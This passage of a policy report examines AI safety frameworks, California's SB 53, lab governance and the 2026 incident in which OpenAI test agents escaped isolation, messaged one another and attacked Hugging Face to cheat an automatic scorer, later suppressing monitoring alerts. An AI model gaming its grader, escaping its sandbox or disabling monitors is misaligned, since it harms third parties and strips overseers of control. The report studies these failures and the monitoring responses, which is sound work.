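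California is still deciding how to use the information it receives. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), described SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. In November 2026 it listed basic choices the state still had to make, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Until California decides how much detail it wants in a framework, companies have little reason to write more than the minimum.

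### Did the laws cause the changes?

The laws clearly caused some of the paperwork, since Anthropic and OpenAI each created a document to satisfy regulators. It is much harder to show that the laws changed how developers test and protect their models.

Some revisions would probably have happened anyway. Google DeepMind's version history shows 263 days between the first and second versions of its framework, 230 between the second and third, and 207 between the third and version 3.1, so the company was already rewriting the document every seven to nine months. The law doesn't seem to have affected the timing of the April 2026 revision, though it may have influenced the content.

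Legislators also copied what companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with rules abroad, found that the most demanding bills failed and those that matched industry practice passed. A company could therefore comply with much of SB 53 on the first day without changing anything. High compliance in 2026 would be weak evidence that the mandate worked, because companies had helped to set the standard before legislators adopted it.

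The obligations also did not start on a single date. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California that the EU Code, which it intended to sign, already created requirements similar to many that the state was considering. Companies also prepared early. A study comparing frameworks from before and after 1 January 2026 would classify Anthropic's compliance framework as "before", although Anthropic wrote it for the law. Moving the cutoff to September 2025, when California passed SB 53, would solve that problem but not the overlap with European requirements.

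The security incidents of 2026 complicate any comparison of developers' conduct before and after the laws took effect. OpenAI tightened its rules for research work in August, after the attack on Hugging Face and during Astra's development. A researcher who compared OpenAI's security in December 2025 with its security a year later would find a large improvement, but SB 53 might have caused none of it. The frameworks in the table at the start of this section are easier to interpret because they all appeared before the attack.

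### What a sound comparison would need

Five companies is a very small sample for statistics. If a researcher judged whether each had become more or less careful since the law, and each judgement were no better than a coin toss, all five would be judged more careful about 3% of the time, and at least four would be 19% of the time. Even a unanimous result would show only that the companies had changed, and they might all have changed for the same reason, unrelated to the law.

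A comparison group would help. Suppose the developers with the heavier duties under SB 53 ran 70% of their promised tests in 2025 and 90% in 2026. Developers just below the revenue threshold went from 60% to 75%. If the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate, the effect of the heavier duties is

(90 − 70) − (75 − 60) = 5 percentage points

rather than 20. The EU sets no minimum revenue, so its rules could apply to both groups and their effect would largely cancel out. Unfortunately, few companies spend enough to train a model above SB 53's computing threshold while earning less than $500 million a year.

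SaferAI's scores from just before SB 53 took effect give researchers a baseline for the written frameworks, and someone could score the 2026 versions in the same way. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the scorers would need to read both the legal text and the voluntary policy and record which promises are binding. Otherwise, they might think a promise had been dropped when it had only moved to the voluntary policy. They should also not know which version came first.

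Stelling and colleagues warned that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment unless developers log their changes and give reasons for them. SB 53 should help because it requires developers to publish a justification for every material change. This is one of the few improvements that researchers could trace directly to the law, at least for companies that hadn't explained their revisions before.

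Measuring conduct would require internal logs that show which tests a company ran, on which version of a model, and whether staff already had access. SB 53's rule on keeping unredacted documents doesn't cover the period before the law, so a study of 2025 would depend on the records companies chose to keep and were willing to share.

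## How does a safety policy bind the researchers inside a laboratory?

A published framework sets out what a company will do, but someone inside the company has to turn it into instructions for the people who start training runs and tests. Calder, the hypothetical developer, promised to give its new model ten attempts at each cyberattack task before staff use it. An engineer who wants to try the model on Monday may wonder whether this covers a half-trained version, whether debugging counts as use, and who can let her go ahead if the testers need until Thursday. She probably won't find the answers in the published framework.

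### Who interprets the rules and who signs off

Anthropic's policy gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making judgement calls on what the policy means, approving decisions to develop or deploy models, and handling reports that someone has broken the rules. According to GovAI, the post dates from the first version of the policy, so it has outlasted the pledge to pause.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the biggest decisions jointly with the chief executive. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, which internal experts draft and colleagues check for weaknesses. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the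 case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening the safeguards. But OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, so it could release a model that the group wanted to hold back. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't specify who can block a release, as a GovAI researcher has complained.

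A chief executive with this much discretion hardly needs a formal exception procedure to skip a test, because deciding that the existing evidence is good enough has much the same result. Anthropic also allows itself to depart from the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, as long as it tracks noteworthy deviations and reports them, usually in the next report. If its engineers switched off a monitor for a week, the company could comply by disclosing this months later.

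Anthropic's staff have ways to object. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Anyone can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. A complaint about the officer can go to a member of the board. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that it had added an informal way for staff to ask about possible violations. This may matter more from day to day, because an engineer is more likely to be unsure about a rule than ready to accuse a colleague.

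The policy is vague about what happens to someone who ignores it. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, document its findings and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and it updates the board every quarter. About once a year, it commissions an outside review that covers only whether it followed its main procedures, so the reviewer could confirm that the officer had signed off on a model without assessing whether that decision was wise.

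The quality of the company's records limits a review like this. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by staff or models. This is one of its plans for AI that can automate research, so such complete logs may not exist yet.

### The steps that Anthropic missed

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in October 2024, is one of the few public accounts of what goes wrong inside a developer. It lists four shortfalls, two of which are the late evaluations and missing test techniques described earlier. In the third, testers measured a model's autonomy with tasks they considered better than those the policy specified, although one reading of the policy required the company to amend the text first. In the fourth, the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin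 in the policy. Its techniques couldn't measure that margin with confidence, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

The testers in this account missed steps because of a deadline, an ambiguous sentence and a requirement they didn't know how to meet. Nobody defied the policy, and a threat of punishment would not have helped the testers work out how to meet that requirement. Researchers elsewhere have probably missed steps for similar reasons.

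Anthropic's remedies are more debatable. In three of the four cases it changed the policy, by lengthening the interval between tests, clarifying the ambiguous passage and adding a note about the safety margin. For the fourth, the missing test techniques, it described a change in practice, which was to start tracking such gaps systematically. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The second conclusion is more reassuring, because a company that responds to missed requirements mainly by relaxing them will comply more often without becoming any safer.

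Outsiders know about these four shortfalls because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found, so the shortfalls do not show that Anthropic was more careless than developers that have disclosed nothing.

### Rules that people have to remember

Suppose Calder's researchers start 5,000 runs a year and have to switch on a monitor for each one by hand. If they remember 98% of the time, 100 runs go unmonitored, although nobody meant to break the rule. Calder could instead program its computing cluster to reject any job without a monitor. Researchers would then have to request any exception, which would leave a record of who asked and who agreed.

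Rules that depend on goodwill need somebody who is willing to slow colleagues down. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies that prioritised product launches. They had trouble expressing ethics in the metrics that their employers rewarded, and they lost useful contacts when companies reorganised their teams. Raising a concern was often personally risky. The study predates the first frontier safety framework, and staff who test models for dangerous abilities may have more standing than ethics staff had then. But a researcher who thinks a test should stop faces the same problem, since the downside of stopping is obvious and the harm it prevents may never become visible.

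A rule built into the computer system avoids this, but it covers only the jobs its designers thought to include. Even if it binds the researchers perfectly, it also has to hold against the model. Both problems contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer over many steps. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they began to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

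Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved channel and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible.

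Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The table lists the main ones, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the alert that finally led to a response.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training were leaving each other messages, and some had reached the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July problems did not understand the significance of this |
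| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a cyberattack test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the tests and, a day later, connected them to Hugging Face |

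The second row is the most troubling. The alarm worked, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and how they were communicating, but then let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next response apparently still didn't know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI was still reviewing how it handled such warnings when it published the report.

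### Which rules covered the test?

OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that this level requires tighter security, as well as protection against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour by the model when staff use it heavily for internal research. It is unclear whether the second requirement applied to ExploitGym, because a company could argue that testing a model is different from deploying it internally.

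If the unreleased model was Critical, stricter rules would certainly have applied, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of Critical models. Nolan quotes a promise to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate standards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the model appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed on a plain reading, but pointed out that the definition mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

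The engineers running ExploitGym could hardly have settled the model's classification themselves. If a model's classification is in doubt, it is also unclear whether any rule that depends on it applies, and staff will reasonably carry on as before until someone senior decides.

### Which safeguards were missing

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. It ran the test without the instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, the filters that block dangerous requests, or the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI later found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100.

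Testing a model without filters makes sense because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack, which the company needs to know before it can choose safeguards for release. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't change what the model does. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it had considered the highest-risk work, but they didn't cover these tests.

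So the researchers do not appear to have ignored a monitoring rule. Their employer had never applied it to them. (California's Attorney General takes a harsher view of the company, and alleges in the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies.)

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked in July, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

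### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. This access was unusually deep, and METR called it an excellent precedent. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail.

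The reviewers, however, concentrated on the agents and on a period that OpenAI had chosen, 7 to 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That period excludes the late May sighting, the decision of 27 June and the response on 19 July. The public therefore has an independent account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff didn't stop them. OpenAI's report also omits the researchers' instructions to the agents, as Forlini notes, so readers can't check how clearly the agents were told to stay inside the test environment.

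After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that no federal rule in the United States requires companies to report on their internal models or on incidents. Since a policy can bind only the staff, investigating their decisions would be at least as useful as investigating the agents.

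### What became compulsory afterwards

OpenAI turned several practices that had depended on the team or the type of work into requirements. The most important, as OpenAI set them out in August, are these:

- Monitoring is mandatory for all training by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards) and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
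- The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
- If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.
- Work that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation, and technical controls keep the riskiest work off the internet.

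The third rule makes stopping a test the default. On 27 June, staff could keep the test running because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the system had put the alert in the most serious category, they would have had to show that it was a false positive. They couldn't have done so, because they had already established that the activity was real. The test should then have stopped eleven days before the agents regained internet access on 8 July.

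The rule still relies on people, since OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause a run, which is weaker than a system that stops it automatically. The company is working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but hasn't named those people in its public summary.

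OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and that the security work has delayed its research considerably. A research team that had to pay for monitoring out of its own computing budget would have a strong reason to do without it, which is a good argument for making the rule compulsory. The company will also be tempted to narrow the rule because of the expense once memories of July fade. Because the rule is OpenAI's own, narrowing it would break a law on safety frameworks only if OpenAI had written the rule into the framework that the law requires it to follow.

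### What prompted the pauses of 2026

In its first pause, immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

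OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and because of evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. The incident must explain the first pause in research, since the company decided that Astra might be Critical only on 7 August, more than two weeks after that pause began. The Preparedness Framework had more influence on the restrictions specific to Astra, because OpenAI applied its strictest controls to the model on the grounds that it might be Critical.

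OpenAI didn't cite any law as a reason for the pause. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to pause after an incident, and the attack reportedly fell outside its reporting rules. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers that same month, so legal caution may have contributed, and OpenAI had no reason to say so publicly. But an attack on another company would probably have led to a pause anyway.

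Anthropic also slowed down, reporting in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, that it had halted external cyberattack tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In February, Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause, though it clarified in April that it remained free to do so. So no promise required the pause. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under competitive pressure, because the pause was partial and short, and its main rival had just slowed down.

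The new controls at OpenAI didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

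Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The test result seems to have stopped the release before the public was exposed to the model, as safety frameworks are meant to do. But the report doesn't show that a rule in the framework forced the decision. After two months of escaped agents, OpenAI's leaders had ample reason to hold back a model that exceeded its permissions, even without a written rule requiring it. SB 53 would have allowed them to release it if they followed their own framework and published the transparency report.

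## What happens when a developer is accused of breaking its own policy?

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The dispute was about what a framework's wording requires. Only California's Attorney General can take such an accusation to court. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, but he concentrated on the attack on Hugging Face, and the title page of his complaint cites two laws much older than SB 53. The suit is largely about whether OpenAI told the public the truth about its tests.

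### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cyberattack ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI launched it with protections against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its advanced capabilities.

The dispute concerned a different set of safeguards, those against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes them as measures to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber ability, and said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

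OpenAI replied that this reading was wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified what it meant in the new model's safety report. According to that report, the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

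On OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on something the company admits it cannot definitively measure. It relies on proxy tests while it develops better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to justify, although a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of a fixed threshold.

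OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two of the model's capabilities in opposite ways. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, but treated it as High as a precaution. It had no definitive measure of autonomy either, but assumed that the model fell short. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cyberattacks, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards.

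Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons, so OpenAI could have adopted its narrower rule on release day and published it as late as 7 March. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it whenever it needs to.

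The ambiguity in OpenAI's framework would help the company more against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest misreading could defeat a false-statement charge. The exemption doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework means. It might read unclear text against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts, or in favour of the company facing a penalty, as they often do with laws that impose penalties.

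The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. This left other developers with no official guidance on how far a company may reinterpret its framework at release.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google faced a related complaint about whether an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, its model for difficult reasoning problems, needed a new safety assessment. Google had promised in its framework at the time to run new evaluations after a significant update, but it set no numerical threshold for "significant". Google and its critics could therefore look at the same test scores and disagree about whether new evaluations were required.

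Transparency reports under SB 53 have the same problem. A developer that classifies an update as minor does not have to publish a report, which leaves outsiders with less information to challenge that classification.

Google's narrower rule of April 2026 makes a complaint like this harder to bring because the duty now depends partly on Google's own view of the risk. A complainant can use benchmark scores to show that performance rose, but would usually need internal documents to show what Google believed.

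### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that the company kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain its models.

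Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the state's suit cites intrusions into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. The state says that OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. This would support the state's claim that the July attack was foreseeable, but only if OpenAI knew about the June intrusion in time.

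OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers have found. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This supports the complaint that OpenAI is being singled out, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own tests. If all the leading developers have found the problem, it is also harder to call the risk unforeseeable.

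Bonta repeated the state's allegations in his newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. The state has not proved any of them, and no court had ruled on them by late November.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The case doesn't depend on an argument based on SB 53, but one is still possible because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a state can use a breach of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful.

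| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state has to show** | The developer broke its framework, made a false statement about compliance, or missed a required document or report | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Harm to a community or a considerable number of people that outweighs the social value of the conduct |
| **Role of the developer's policy** | Central, unless the breach concerns a report | Evidence that public statements were misleading | None is necessary |
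| **What the state can seek** | Up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, return of money, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant | A court order to end the nuisance |

California has practical reasons to prefer its older laws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. To penalise OpenAI under SB 53 for its testing, California would have to identify a specific promise in the framework that the company broke, and OpenAI would contest what the promise meant and which of its two frameworks was binding. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on a blog post or a safety report as readily as on a framework.

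The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, so the state could bring it even against a developer that had fully followed a weak policy, and SB 53 allows weak policies. But the state has to show widespread harm, and the best-documented victim is one company. It will probably have to point to the other incidents and argue that the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet is enough. OpenAI could argue that testing dangerous models has great social value because a company needs to know what a model can do before it chooses safeguards. California's position is that *unsafe* testing has too little value to justify the harm, which leaves the company free to run the same tests in a more secure environment.

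A court order could also change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure testing environments in place. OpenAI already requires much of this of its staff, but it can relax its own rules when they become expensive, and it would have to go back to the judge to relax a court order. The disadvantage is that a judge with no background in AI would supervise technical rules that the legislature deliberately left to developers.

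The fines are hard to predict because they depend on how the court counts violations. In an unrelated complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General described the penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition, but what counts as one act isn't obvious. Suppose the court treated each of 80 escaped-agent incidents as one violation. The two named defendants would owe

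80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If the court instead counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, the same formula would give $5 billion. SB 53's cap would allow up to $80 million for 80 violations, provided the state could show that each incident broke a duty under that law.

California could have brought both claims without SB 53, so OpenAI faced some legal risk for careless testing and misleading assurances even when its framework was voluntary. When researchers compare conduct before and after a mandate, developers in the earlier period were already under some legal pressure, though it was weaker and less specific.

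### How a voluntary promise becomes a legal risk

A company that publishes a voluntary policy is making a claim to customers and investors about how it works. If the claim is false and likely to mislead the public, a state can treat it as a deceptive business practice, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The legal risk depends heavily on the wording. In each row of the table below, Calder, the hypothetical developer, skips its cyberattack test. The right-hand column gives a rough estimate of its risk under a general law on misleading statements.

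| What Calder has told the public | Risk of liability |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of our work" | Low, because the statement is too vague to prove false |
| "We plan to test models before staff use them" | Some, especially if Calder never meant to run the test or kept repeating the promise after dropping it |
| "We test every model before staff use it" | High, because the statement is specific and false |
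| Nothing | None for misleading the public, though Calder may still be liable for harm that its model causes |

The last row shows the main weakness of this kind of enforcement. Under general law, a company can be punished for breaking a promise but has no duty to make one, so a cautious lawyer might recommend saying as little as possible. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, so they can't stay silent, but the framework can still be vague, as in the first row, while covering the required topics.

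OpenAI's position is closer to the third row, if the state's account is right. Bonta's office says the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A court would compare that admission with the earlier assurances, and would have to decide whether they covered internal tests or only customer products.

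Florida made a similar argument about a product in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe. Four of the ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, and PPC Land (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. Florida can argue that customers were misled about a product they used. California's case is less conventional because the people at risk from a secret test may not have heard of OpenAI's assurances, let alone relied on them.

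On 12 November, four days before California's lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. They want the companies to stop developing AI further, arguing that the companies can't adequately control the systems they build. A halt would affect developers whether or not they had kept to their policies.

A developer's promises can also become binding through an agreement with the state. When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Campaigners at the Economic Security Project have asked Bonta to evaluate whether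 OpenAI's governance and its adherence to the agreement provide enough independent oversight. Such an agreement can be more specific than a general law, but a state can demand one only when a company needs its consent.

### How breaches come to light

None of these laws deters a company that expects nobody to discover a breach. The 2026 cases provide some evidence about who discovers breaches and how.

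A developer has the logs and the staff to find its own breaches, and much of what the public knows about OpenAI's incidents came from OpenAI. But companies don't report everything they know. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to more than 80 when dealing with Bonta's office. The two figures may not use the same definition of an incident, and IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. But the public total is only about a third of the number the state obtained, a gap too large to treat public disclosure as a reliable count.

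A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If agents do this unnoticed, the logs may be incomplete.

Openness also carries a legal risk. California used OpenAI's disclosures to build its case, so a developer that had published nothing might have been harder to sue. This is the most persuasive part of OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. A state that wants candid reports could reduce penalties for breaches that a company discloses promptly, as long as the company still had to fix the problem.

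Outside watchdogs such as The Midas Project compare what a company promised with what it later published. They work quickly, and The Midas Project made its complaint within a week of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. But they can't see safeguards that a company never mentioned, which is why the group said only, according to Nolan, that OpenAI "didn't appear" to have used the misalignment safeguards. They also can't demand documents or sue under SB 53.

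Outside researchers have found further cases of OpenAI's agents interacting with websites and with one another in unintended ways, though NPR notes that they have found fewer than the company admitted to. Victims and researchers can detect an incident only if it leaves traces outside the laboratory. If Calder skipped its cyberattack test and nothing went wrong, outsiders would see nothing unusual.

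An employee may know about a skipped test on the day it should have happened, but SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only employees with responsibility for safety. An early California State Assembly analysis described protection for "employees of frontier model developers who report certain risks or noncompliance" without mentioning that limit, although the analysis was a summary and may have left it out.

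SB 53's limit on which staff it protects is hard to defend. Suppose an engineer at Calder who builds training software notices that the company has switched off its monitoring. She may be the only person who has seen the problem, but SB 53 probably doesn't protect her because she isn't on the safety team. It probably doesn't protect a contractor who runs the tests either, because a contractor isn't an employee. California's general whistleblower law can protect an employee who reports illegal conduct, but the engineer would have to work out whether Calder had broken a law. Since SB 53 permits weak frameworks, very dangerous conduct could still be legal. The narrow rule spares companies disputes with staff who know little about safety, but requiring employees to have reasonable grounds would achieve much the same.

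Legal protection also works only if people trust it. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Fifteen state attorneys general had already pressed the company in August to protect staff who report harmful conduct (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta's office has since asked anyone with relevant information to come forward (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

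A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, which can include documents a company would never publish. The August subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) covers OpenAI's employees, officers, board members, parent companies and affiliates, so the company can't avoid it by keeping a document in a different subsidiary. Six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat, almost word for word, an earlier letter from the fifteen attorneys general, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. OpenAI could have declined to answer the letter, but ignoring a subpoena has legal consequences.

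Alabama also asked for the names of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. These people would be excellent witnesses, and their names could show that managers had known about a problem. But staff who expect a prosecutor to see their names may stop putting concerns in writing. Investigators could reduce this risk by asking for the concerns first and for names only when needed.

Subpoenas also come late and depend on cooperation. Bonta served his in September, two months after the attack. His office says that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's description is accurate, investigators had received very little about internal decisions, such as why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Investigators also need to know what to ask for,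 and Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

An auditor can look for breaches before anyone complains, which a prosecutor rarely does. Illinois's auditors could therefore catch a skipped test that harmed nobody and that no employee reported, though a yearly audit could come months after the company released the model.

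Auditors would have had more trouble with GPT-5.3-Codex. They could have checked whether the misalignment safeguards were in place, which The Midas Project could only infer. But to say whether OpenAI had substantially complied, they would have had to decide whether High cyber ability was enough to require those safeguards. OpenAI would have been paying them, and a developer that disliked its auditor's answer could choose a different one the following year. If the auditor rejected the company's reading, its public summary would reveal the disagreement, but if it accepted that reading without comment, the public might never learn that the wording was in doubt.

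## How have scientists responded to mandatory research rules?

Laws on AI safety frameworks are too new for anyone to know how people respond to them over several years. Conferences, journals, funders and legislators have imposed rules on scientists for much longer, and some researchers have measured the response. Scientists usually hand in a form if they can't submit a paper without it. They change the work itself less often, and mainly when someone checks it and can withhold money or publication.

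### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every author to add a statement on the broader impact of the work, including possible harm. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, although they could still reject one on ethical grounds.

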